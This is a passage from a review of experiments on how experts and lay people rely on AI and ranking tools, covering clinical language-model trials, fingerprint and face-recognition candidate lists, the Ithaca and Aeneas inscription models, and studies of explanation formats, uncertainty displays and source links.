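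Most of the language-model experiments used vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient. Someone has already decided which facts belong in a vignette, so it does not test whether a doctor asks the right question or notices something during an examination. The doctor also cannot order another test when the AI's suggestion seems odd, wait to see whether a treatment works or ask a colleague. Doctors ordinarily catch wrong diagnoses in these ways, so the experiments may exaggerate the harm from wrong advice. But participants may also be more careful than usual, because they have few distractions and know that researchers are studying their decisions, and nobody knows which effect is generally larger.

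Accuracy on a fixed set of cases may also miss much of what clinicians want from a tool. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often don't show when a system is useful. For example, a doctor might reject a suggested diagnosis but order a valuable test because of it, and a measure of agreement would record only the rejection.

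Nearly all of these experiments gave clinicians a single grade, percentage or diagnosis as advice, so the results are less informative about matrices of rival hypotheses and hybrid explanations. Qazi's scoring system came closest to addressing these formats because it credited evidence for and against a diagnosis.

Newer models have since surpassed the ones used in these trials, which were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1. This matters most for Goh's trial, because its result depended on what GPT-4 could do and how physicians used it. It matters less for trials in which researchers planted the errors, because a doctor's response to a false statement doesn't depend much on which model wrote the rest of the text. But better models make errors less often, and the remaining errors may well occur in cases that are difficult for doctors too. Testing doctors under those conditions would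 take a much larger experiment. Qazi's 44 physicians made 264 judgements in total, so if the advice had been wrong in one case out of 100, they would have seen only two or three errors.

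## Experiments with forensic examiners and historians

Fingerprint examiners get a ranked list of people who might have left a mark, and historians can now get a similar list of words that might fill a gap in a damaged inscription. In most of the clinical experiments, doctors got a single answer instead. A ranked list shows rival hypotheses, as a differential diagnosis does, but its order is still a kind of recommendation.

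### How a fingerprint database ranks its candidates

Police forces store the fingerprints of known people in an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) and search it to find who left a mark at a crime scene. Gibb and Riemen (2023) describe the steps in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. An examiner first decides whether the mark is good enough to search. The software, the examiner or both then identify its minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. The software searches for stored prints with a similar arrangement of minutiae and lists the candidates in order of similarity. The examiner typically compares the top 10 to 20 with the mark by eye.

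The examiner can make a false identification, which links the mark to somebody who didn't leave it, or a false exclusion, which rules out the person who did. Gibb and Riemen cite a study by the FBI and the research organisation Noblis that put the rates at 0.1% for false identifications and 7.5% for false exclusions. They also warn that larger databases produce more "close non-matches", very similar prints from different people. An innocent suspect whom detectives found by other means will usually have prints that look quite unlike the mark. But an innocent person at the top of an AFIS list is there because the software searched a huge number of prints for the ones most like the mark.

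### Moving the true match up and down the list

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the order of candidate prints in a list affects examiners. They inserted 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each into the normal casework of 23 examiners. In the lists that contained the matching print, they placed it first, close to first, close to last or last.

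The position of the match affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive, especially when they spent little time on it. False identifications were more common at the top of the list, and examiners sometimes made them when the true match was further down. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, add that examiners spent more time on whichever print came first. This could explain both errors, since examiners have more chances to find a resemblance in a print they study for longer and are more likely to miss a real one in a later print they look at briefly.

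The software's similarity scores had no effect on the examiners. They may have ignored the scores because the order of the candidates already showed which one the software ranked highest.

Examiners have good reason to expect the match at the top of the list, because most matches in ordinary casework are there. The experiment deliberately broke this pattern, so it probably exaggerates how many matches examiners miss at work. Suppose an examiner misses 5% of the matches at the top of a list and 15% of those lower down. If matches appeared equally often in the four positions that Dror and Wertheim used, the examiner would miss 12.5% of them. If 95% of matches were at the top, the examiner would miss 5.5%.

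The false identifications are harder to excuse. A court treats the examiner's conclusion as an expert comparison of two prints. If the ranking partly influenced that conclusion, a prosecutor who cites both the database hit and the examiner's opinion is counting some of the same evidence twice, as happened in the Bossetti map with the DNA match and the court ruling.

### Faces shown with scores or background information

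Face-recognition software also returns a list of candidates for a person to review, after comparing an image such as a security-camera frame with a database of photographs. Stewart and Kukucka report that even professional facial examiners make errors about 30% of the time in simulated searches. Mistaken matches have led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

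Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 American adults, who were not recruited for any expertise, to carry out two simulated searches. In each, participants compared a real image of a criminal suspect with three candidates, rated each face's similarity from 1 to 7, and chose one candidate or none. In one search, the researchers randomly gave the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison when this crime took place, and one as having served in the Coast Guard. The last column of the table includes only participants who chose a candidate (110 in the first search and 84 in the second).

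| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar crimes in the past | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

People rated a face as more similar to the suspect's when it had a high score, but they were not more likely to choose it. A criminal record raised the similarity ratings only slightly, yet people chose the candidate who had one about half the time. Stewart and Kukucka conclude that both kinds of information make it harder to identify the right person. Their results support this for the criminal record, but for the scores they show only a change in the similarity ratings.

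The background information may have influenced participants more than the scores did partly because the two searches used different faces. All the faces in the search with scores were of White men and all those in the search with background information were of Black men, while most participants were White. People find faces of another race harder to compare, and background information has more influence on difficult comparisons. The results therefore don't establish that stories persuade people more than numbers do, even though the scores had no effect on Dror and Wertheim's examiners either.

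Many participants also paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had just seen, and 22 chose the man who was in prison at the time of the crime. Stewart and Kukucka argue that inattention weakens such effects, so the true bias may be larger. Professionals working on a real case might pay more attention, but that would not necessarily make them less biased. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it did students.

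All of the candidates were presumably innocent, so everyone who chose one made a mistake. In the search with scores, 74% of participants chose one, compared with 57% in the other search. Real lists are longer, which makes the task harder. *Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition* reports experiments in which the number of candidates had a large effect on the performance of both inexperienced and experienced reviewers. An agency that lengthens the list to avoid missing the right person may therefore make that person harder to recognise.

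### Recording the trace before seeing the suspect

Fingerprint examiners can also reason backwards. A mark from a crime scene is often smudged, while the suspect's print is clear, and an examiner who has seen the clear print may begin to find its features in the smudges. Such circular reasoning contributed to the FBI's best-known fingerprint error, the wrongful identification of Brandon Mayfield in 2004 after an AFIS search. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory adopted a more linear procedure partly in response to an official inquiry into that case.

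Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure designed to prevent this. The examiner first studies the trace alone, records its features and states a level of confidence. The examiner sees the reference print only after that, and then compares the two. The examiner may revise the first analysis, but only within limits, and must document the changes.

An expanded version applies the same idea to all the information in a case. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should begin with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. A forensic pathologist, for example, should examine the body before learning anything else about the death. Experts should never receive information that the task doesn't require, such as a suspect's criminal record.

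The Dutch national police have built much of this into their AFIS. The person who launches a search doesn't assess its result, and a second examiner looks through the candidates. If one seems to match, two more examiners analyse the mark independently, and the system shows each the reference print only after they have finished. If they disagree, three others may take over, and if they can't agree either, the most cautious opinion prevails. The candidate list omits names but still shows scores.

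Gibb and Riemen write that the Dutch police are considering whether to remove the scores and shuffle the list. Shuffling would stop examiners from favouring the first print because of its rank, but the work would take longer. In a list of 15, the match would be eighth on average instead of usually first, and a tired examiner might miss it there. Dror and Wertheim's results suggest that this risk is real, since examiners who don't know that a list is shuffled may still neglect the bottom. Examiners would need to know about the shuffling, and managers would have to give them time to compare every print properly.

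In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim tested the assumption behind sequential unmasking, that a reference print can change how an examiner reads a mark. Examiners judged whether a mark was good enough to use, either alone or beside a reference print. They were more inclined to call a mark suitable when they saw it beside a print from a different person, even when the mark was highly unsuitable.

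This is a good reason to analyse the mark first, but the experiment concerned suitability, not the final conclusion. To find out whether the full procedure prevents false identifications, researchers would have to compare examiners who follow it with examiners who don't, on prints whose sources are known. Such a trial should also count false exclusions. A clear reference print can draw an examiner's attention to a real feature they overlooked in the smudged mark, and if a strict limit on revisions stops them from adding it, they could wrongly exclude the person who left the mark. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) studied such revisions in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*. A laboratory can examine its own revisions only if it keeps a record of both stages.

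### Language models as forensic assistants

Researchers have begun to test general-purpose language models on forensic evidence, so far mostly by asking experts to grade the output. In *AI as a decision support tool in forensic image analysis*, ten forensic experts rated what ChatGPT-4, Claude and Gemini wrote about 30 crime scene images. The average score for overall reliability was 7.4 out of 10. The models scored highest for describing what was in the images (7.6) and lowest for identifying evidence (7.1).

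One expert thought that such a quick overview could help with the initial assessment of a scene when time is short. An omission could also do the most damage at that stage, because investigators can't go back for an object that nobody collected, even though they can reinterpret a photograph years later. Average ratings are a poor measure of this risk, since a description can miss one crucial item and still be accurate about everything else.

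*Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death* used a similar method. Two forensic experts scored GPT-4o, OpenAI o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the accuracy of their conclusions and the quality of their reasoning. All four models completed the task and used forensic terminology correctly. *Generative artificial intelligence in forensic science education* (2026) looked at what forensic science students thought of AI support for decisions at crime scenes.

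None of this measures examiners' reliance, which would require their own conclusions from before they saw the model's answers.

### Ithaca and damaged Greek inscriptions

Epigraphers study texts written on durable materials such as stone and metal. Many of these inscriptions are broken or worn, and others have been moved far from where they were made. Epigraphers fill the gaps in a text by looking for parallels, which are other inscriptions with similar wording. They estimate the date and place of origin from clues such as names, dialect and the shapes of letters.

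*Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) presented Ithaca, a neural network trained on 78,608 Greek inscriptions. It helps historians restore inscriptions and estimate where and when they were written. For a gap in the text, it offers 20 possible restorations in order of probability. It also ranks 84 regions as possible places of origin and gives a probability for each decade between 800 BC and AD 800. Coloured maps of the text show which words most influenced a prediction. Ithaca dated one Athenian inscription to 413 BC, within the range historians had proposed. The map highlighted the word for "generals" and the name of Nikias, who had a major role in the Athenian expedition to Sicily.

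To test restoration, the researchers hid one to ten letters of undamaged text, so they knew the right answer. Two graduate students of ancient history, each with seven years of training, filled the gaps. Without Ithaca, but with the training collection to search for parallels, they restored 25% of the gaps correctly. Ithaca's first suggestion was right for 62% of the gaps. When the students could see its 20 suggestions, they were right for 72%.

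The improvement is large, but the students started from a low baseline. They averaged 50 restorations in two hours, or less than two and a half minutes each. Assael and colleagues also acknowledge that the students were not yet equal to established specialists. A specialist with a week to spend on one stone would presumably improve less.

The figures show that the students weren't simply copying Ithaca's first suggestion. If their texts were about as hard for Ithaca as the rest of the test set, always accepting that suggestion would have given them a score of about 62%. To reach 72%, they must have rejected a wrong first suggestion and found the right wording in at least ten cases out of 100, or roughly a quarter of the 38 in which the first suggestion was wrong. The longer list made this easier, since it contained the right wording 78% of the time. But an average can't show how often a wrong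 suggestion led them to abandon a correct idea of their own.

### Aeneas and the use of parallels

Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) introduced Aeneas, a successor for Latin trained on about 176,000 inscriptions. Aeneas can use a photograph as well as the text to estimate where an inscription came from, and it can fill gaps of unknown length. Its list of 20 restorations contains the right one 73% of the time for gaps of up to ten letters, and 58% of the time when the length is unknown. It also retrieves parallels from the whole collection and ranks them by relevance.

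The company tested Aeneas on 60 texts with 23 historians who regularly work with inscriptions. The historians first restored, dated and placed the texts without help, then did so with either the parallels alone or both the parallels and the predictions. The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist That Can Date and Decode Ancient Latin* gives the results for dating, which appear below with those for Ithaca. The character error rate measures how far a restoration is from the correct letters, so lower is better.

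| Measure | Historians alone | Model alone | Historians with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ithaca, correct restorations | 25.3% | 61.8% | 71.7% |
| Ithaca, character error rate | 59.6% | 26.3% | 18.3% |
| Aeneas, average dating error | 31 years | 13 years | 14 years |

Historians using Aeneas also did better at restoring texts and identifying their place of origin than either historians or Aeneas alone. In dating, they did no better than Aeneas alone, although the one-year gap is too small to suggest that the historians made the model's estimates worse. Historians may have had less to add to dating because Aeneas could compare the wording with that of thousands of dated texts.

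Scimex's *AI could help us decipher fragmented ancient texts* reports that the historians found the suggested context useful in 90% of cases and that their confidence in key tasks rose by 44%. Higher confidence is good only if it rises mainly when the answers are right. Rosbach's pathologists also felt more confident with an AI's help, but it led them to make some new mistakes.

A parallel is another inscription with its own date, place and edition, so a historian can look it up and check whether it comes from the same region and period, whether it is the same type of text, and whether the proposed phrase really survives on the stone. If a program only proposes a phrase for a gap, the historian has to judge from memory whether it sounds right. In one test, Aeneas was given the text of an altar and retrieved another altar from the same region, although it was given no information that the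 two were connected. A historian could compare the altars and decide whether the resemblance was meaningful.

Aeneas finds parallels by comparing embeddings, the same kind of numerical representation that Pareschi's proposal uses to weigh evidence. The method is much safer in Aeneas because it is used to suggest documents a historian might want to read, and the historian still judges what they prove.

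Parallels don't independently confirm a prediction, because they come from the same collection that produced it. They can also contain guesses, since modern editors print their own restorations in square brackets and Ithaca's training texts included many of these. A historian who overlooks the brackets could make the mistake epigraphers call "history from square brackets", restoring one gap by relying on another scholar's guess about a different one.

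A search for similar texts also works best for formulaic ones. The writer Jason Colavito gave Aeneas about two-thirds of a complete first-century inscription from Germany. He told The Debrief that it got the style, the approximate date and many common words right but was "not even close" on names and numbers. Names and numbers are often what historians most want to know, and they are the hardest part to check against parallels, because similar epitaphs can confirm the usual wording but not the identity of the person buried.

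### Language models in the archive

Most historians mainly interpret letters, newspapers and official records. *LLMs4All* (2025) lists several ways language models could help, including transcribing handwriting, summarising long documents and generating hypotheses about social or political change. It also warns that the models generally don't cite specific sources, which makes their answers hard to verify. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which historians question a model about a collection of documents they have chosen, so they can at least look for a claim in a limited set of texts.

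*Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025) divides the work into structuring data, detecting patterns and explaining historical change. The first two are easier to test because a researcher can compare a transcription with the manuscript or count the relevant letters a search missed. Explanations of historical change are harder to test because, as in the debate about Ludwig's death, researchers have no manuscript to check the answer against.

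*Conversing with antiquity*, by Sommerschield, Tsangalidou and Assael, connects Google's language model Gemini to Aeneas and Ithaca so that historians can ask questions about inscriptions in ordinary language and receive a written commentary. The paper demonstrates the system on a lead tablet from Bath, on which a woman named Basilia cursed whoever had stolen her silver ring. Aeneas placed the tablet within the ranges of date and place that historians had proposed, and the system explained which features of the text supported that placement.

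Such a commentary is synthesized automatically and needs more checking than a list of parallels. Aeneas makes the prediction but Gemini writes the commentary, so a plausible reason in the text may not be what led to the prediction. A historian can still test whether the reason is sound. Sommerschield and colleagues present three case studies, which show what the system can produce but not whether historians catch its mistakes.

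### Judging reliance when nobody knows the answer

Researchers can score these experiments because they know the correct answers. *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* (2020) notes that when researchers have collected the prints themselves, they know who left each one, so some conclusions are provably wrong. In restoration experiments, researchers hide letters they already know, so they can check what historians propose. In real work, examiners don't know who left the mark and historians can't see the missing letters.

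Dates fall in between, because the "correct" date is usually an editor's estimate. For decades, many historians held that no Athenian public document with an older, three-stroke form of the letter sigma could be later than 446/5 BC. In 1990, scholars used photographic enhancement and laser scanning to redate one such decree from 458 to 418 BC, and others were redated later. Assael and colleagues removed a group of the disputed decrees from Ithaca's training data and had it date them. Its estimates averaged 421 BC, within about five years of the new dates, while the dates in the collection were about 27 years off. An experiment that used the collection as its answer key would have scored Ithaca's estimates as errors and a historian's acceptance of them as over-reliance.

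Ithaca's agreement with the new dates is useful evidence because the model works from transcriptions, which don't show the shape of a sigma. This evidence is not fully independent, since scholars may have used the old rule to date some of the inscriptions in Ithaca's training data.

Restorations can have the same problem. *Apollo Restore* (2026), which presents a newer model for Greek texts, includes a building inscription from Roman Cyprus with a gap after "they erected it". The editor restored the phrase as "from their own means". The model's first suggestion was "in year", the start of a date, and its second matched the editor's. A scorer would count the first suggestion as an error. But the editor's phrase is also a conjecture, so the test measures agreement with the editor, who is probably right.

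A tool can show a disagreement among experts instead of settling it. Historians have long argued about when the emperor Augustus composed the *Res Gestae*, an account of his own achievements. Aeneas gave a small peak of probability around 10–1 BC and a larger one around AD 10–20, matching the two main theories. A single average date would have been misleading. For example, if 30% of the probability were at 5 BC and 70% at AD 15, the average would be about AD 9, which neither theory proposes.

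Researchers can still learn something about reliance without an answer key by showing experts the same evidence twice and changing only the accompanying information. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. If an examiner decides once that two prints match and once that they don't, one of those judgements must be wrong. Among 100 pairs of prints judged twice, 17 such reversals would mean at least 17 errors in 200 judgements, or 8.5%, even if nobody knew which judgements were wrong. A change to "inconclusive" is harder to count as an error. Examiners would also reverse some judgements without any new information, so the experiment needs a group that repeats the task without it.

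Stewart and Kukucka suggest another method, which is to include people known to be innocent, such as someone who died before the crime, in the candidate list. An examiner who chooses one of these "fillers" has definitely made a mistake, even if the case is unsolved. A laboratory could also put the fillers at random positions in the list. If examiners chose them more often at the top than at the bottom, the difference would show how much the ranking influenced them. Examiners would have to make extra comparisons, and the fillers would have to look as similar to the trace as real candidates do.

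No published study appears to have tested historians with deliberately wrong output, as Dratsch and Qazi did with doctors. This would be easy to do with inscriptions. A researcher could hide letters that survive on the stone, ask historians to restore them, and then show a list with a plausible but wrong phrase at the top. Some of the errors should be in names and numbers, where comparison with similar texts is least likely to expose a mistake. For a question such as how Ludwig died, nobody knows which conclusions are wrong, so the researcher could instead plant a false detail, such as a citation of a letter that doesn't exist or a wrong date for a document, and count how many historians look it up.

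## Experiments on the form of an explanation

A doctor can receive the same AI diagnosis as a single name, as the first item in a list, or at the end of several paragraphs of reasoning. Most experiments with experts have kept the form of the advice fixed and varied only whether it was right. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the form in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis.

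A control group of 24 radiologists worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output for each case, including any mistakes, in one of three formats. The first gave a diagnosis with either no explanation or a short one that mostly repeated the case. The second gave a differential diagnosis of five conditions, ranked from most to least likely, with a brief justification for each. The third gave a single diagnosis with the step-by-step reasoning that led to it.

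| Format | Radiologists | Cases GPT-4 got right | Gain over no AI | Answers that followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list | 30 | 13 of 20 | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points | 30% |

For the ranked list, the table counts only the first diagnosis. The last column shows ranges because GPT-4 sometimes gave a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation and sometimes got both wrong.

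The gains from the bare diagnosis and the list could easily be due to chance, but the gain from step-by-step reasoning is unlikely to be (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Step-by-step reasoning beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. Specialists who judged cases from their own field also did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the list.

The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors learn to make a differential diagnosis to avoid settling on one condition too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five conditions looks complete, so doctors stop looking for others. The list was also less varied in practice than it looked. The right diagnosis came first in 13 of the 20 cases, second in three and was missing from the other four, so the third, fourth and fifth conditions were never correct.

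### How much of the gain came from the format

GPT-4 gave different diagnoses in the different formats, and the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also got better advice. Suppose that, in every format, radiologists are right in 90% of cases when GPT-4's first diagnosis is right and in 40% when it is wrong. They would then score 80% with the step-by-step output, 77.5% with the bare diagnosis and 72.5% with the list. Better advice would explain 7.5 points of the step-by-step format's 9.7-point lead over the list, but only 2.5 points of its 7.2-point lead over the bare diagnosis.

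The difference between a better diagnosis and a better presentation matters to anyone who wants to know how experts read explanations. A hospital may not care, since asking for reasoning would give it whatever improvement there is in both. In a regression that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare diagnosis, and 2.8 times as high as with the list. This is fair evidence that the format itself helped, but the step-by-step output was wrong in only four cases and the list's first diagnosis in seven, and the regression can't fully correct for how tempting each wrong diagnosis was.

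Spitzer and colleagues also compared the formats using only the eight cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, and the advantage disappeared. Radiologists were right in 94.0% of these cases with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. If GPT-4 had been wrong in one of the eight cases, radiologists who always followed it would have scored 87.5%, so it was probably right in all or nearly all of them. The comparison therefore suggests that the format matters little when the advice is right, but it provides almost no evidence about wrong advice.

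Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning worked because it let radiologists check the diagnosis and reject it when the reasoning was bad. Their figures support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare diagnosis, which offered almost no reasoning to check. They also agreed with 94% of correct diagnoses when the step-by-step reasoning was faulty and 91% when it was sound. A radiologist who already recognises the condition can reasonably ignore a bad argument for it, but these results are not what one would expect if radiologists had used the reasoning mainly as a check.

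The figures for following wrong diagnoses also measure only agreement, because there is no earlier judgement to compare them with. If the list's wrong first choices happened to be mistakes that radiologists often make on their own, the list would look worse than it was.

The radiologists found the formats about equally helpful, so a hospital couldn't have identified the better one by asking them. GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists, so a format could raise accuracy just by making them more willing to agree with the model.

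The experiment doesn't settle whether tools should show rival hypotheses. The list was ranked, and no diagnosis on it got as full an argument as the single diagnosis in the step-by-step format. A table like the one for Ludwig's death doesn't rank hypotheses by probability, and it shows evidence for and against each one. Researchers could test that kind of display by listing the diagnoses in random order, with an equally detailed case for and against each. Highlighted regions of an image would also need a separate test because, as Spitzer and colleagues point out, research on them has mostly been about finding lesions rather than identifying what they are.

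### Reasoning that arrives after the list

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 28 physicians each diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases from real admission records. The physicians all worked at one hospital in Chengdu and ranged from doctors who had just finished their residency to consultant blood specialists. They gave a first diagnosis unaided, a second after seeing the ten conditions that OpenAI's o1 model listed as most likely, and a final one after seeing the model's reasoning.

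The list improved the diagnoses, mainly those of doctors who weren't blood specialists. Adding the reasoning brought no significant further improvement. The list barely helped in Spitzer's experiment, but the doctors there had different needs. A general physician may never have seen a case of Erdheim–Chester disease, one of the conditions in this study, and could benefit from merely reading its name. Spitzer's radiologists had an average of almost 14 years' medical experience, and most of their cases called for standard textbook knowledge, so they needed help choosing between familiar diagnoses more than they needed new names.

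When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the odds that a physician failed to improve were 46 times as high as when the list contained it, and 54 times as high after the physicians had seen the reasoning. These figures suggest that the reasoning didn't help physicians compensate for a bad list. They are too imprecise to show that it made matters worse, since their confidence intervals run from about 6 or 7 to several thousand. The lack of benefit is understandable because reasoning from the same model will mostly support the conditions already on its list.

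Yu and colleagues conclude that such lists can mislead doctors. That is plausible, but their measure doesn't distinguish physicians who gave up a correct diagnosis from those who were wrong from the start and got no help. Much of the effect could be a lack of benefit rather than harm. The physicians also rated the model's output lower when the right diagnosis was missing, but they did so after learning the answer, so the ratings don't show that anyone noticed the problem in time.

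### A warning about the AI's bias

An explanation can describe the weaknesses of an AI system instead of defending a particular recommendation it made. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 American lay people who decided whether to grant parole. Participants worked alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the AI was against Black or White candidates. They agreed with the AI in 58.9% of decisions without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their accuracy stayed close to 60% in all three conditions, and they found the version with the chart harder to use.

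The researchers made up both the recommendations and the charts. Half of the recommendations were right, and participants agreed with them only slightly more often than chance, so the chart had little over-reliance to correct. A chart that showed strong bias also did not indicate that the recommendation beside it was wrong. The result is a reason to doubt that a general warning changes how often people follow a tool, but it is weak evidence about explanations that give reasons for a particular answer.

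The study's more positive claim, that the charts made people's decisions fairer, has a statistical problem. Daish and colleagues calculated the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for White candidates. The average gap fell from 26.6 points when participants worked alone to 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the chart. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and small samples produce larger gaps by chance. A person with no racial bias who was right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but this difference could have produced the whole improvement.

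### Length, tone and arguments on both sides

Researchers have mostly studied the details of wording with lay people, who often can't judge an answer from their own knowledge. Experts usually can, at least partly, so these details may affect them less.

Length alone can make an answer more convincing. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 Americans to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right, using only the explanation that came with it. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This is a particular danger for hybrid hypotheses, which take longer to explain than simple ones. Each added claim lengthens the explanation, which can make it more convincing even though, by the conjunction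 rule, the whole account becomes less probable.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 320 lay people to predict whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Only the neutral explanation led people to follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did, although the researchers had expected reliance to increase with persuasiveness. No version detectably changed accuracy. The extremely persuasive explanations used exaggerated language, which may have put people off.

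Sober prose therefore does not protect against over-reliance, and professionals are more likely to encounter it than a sales pitch. Marusich and colleagues also found signs that the explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. These signs appeared even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been correct, which forensic examiners and historians rarely do.

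An explanation can also give reasons against the answer it accompanies. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants, in five groups of 25, judged whether each answer was correct.

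| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the two-sided explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than any other group. However, the paper reports no significance tests, and with about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the 7-point difference from the group without an explanation is only about one standard error. The table therefore doesn't fully support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The full reasoning led to the same overall accuracy, 60.4%. It made people accept many more right answers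 and hardly changed how often they accepted wrong ones, which doesn't fit the paper's description of reasoning as merely persuasive.

The same experiment gives a good reason not to judge explanations by how much people like them. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, a higher rate than for any other format. But a different model had written that argument after R1 had already answered, so participants mistook a well-written defense of R1's answer for insight into its reasoning. R1's own reasoning got the lowest rating, 56.5%.

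Arguments on both sides may also make people less confident in general. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people who read one-sided or two-sided explanations were less confident than people who read retrieved passages, whether their own judgement was right or wrong. Like evaluative AI, a two-sided explanation gives evidence against a hypothesis, but it still comes with a recommended answer.

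### Saying how uncertain the answer is

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues opened explanations with words that expressed low, medium or high confidence. People became better at judging which answers were right when these words matched the model's internal probability for its answer. A phrase such as "I am not sure" is therefore useful when it reflects that probability, but the same caution added to every answer does not help readers tell which answers are right.

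Where a tool shows its uncertainty also matters. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 lay people with university degrees eight difficult medical questions and GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a colour for every word, or a map of the arguments for and against the answer, each with a score.

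Colouring the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, the opposite of what a designer would want from a warning. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The probability a model gives a word also reflects whether another word would have fitted equally well, so it is a poor guide to whether the claim is true. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) similarly cautions that highlighting uncertain words can leave people's confidence poorly matched to whether they were right to follow the advice.

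The map result matters more for expert tools because the map resembles the argument maps and interference maps that designers have proposed for them. People who saw it were less confident in their own answers but checked them less. They searched the web for about 25% of the questions, compared with 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and they opened fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the map was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. If so, people should have become more accurate or at least faster, and they did neither. Another possible explanation is that a neat display of arguments for and against made people feel that somebody had already investigated the question. The scores in the map came from the model itself, and the researchers did not select them for quality, so people were using the model's own assessment to check its answer.

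### Source links and visible contradictions

Links to sources had a more selective effect than explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American lay people factual questions with surprising answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. The AI was wrong half the time.

| What accompanied the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
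|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and source links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The explanation made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Links made them follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often. When people saw only the answer, they followed wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

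The best format again depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, the AI was right 50% of the time, and links alone led to the most correct answers, about 53%. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, an explanation with links would lead to the most correct answers, about 74%, compared with about 69% for links alone.

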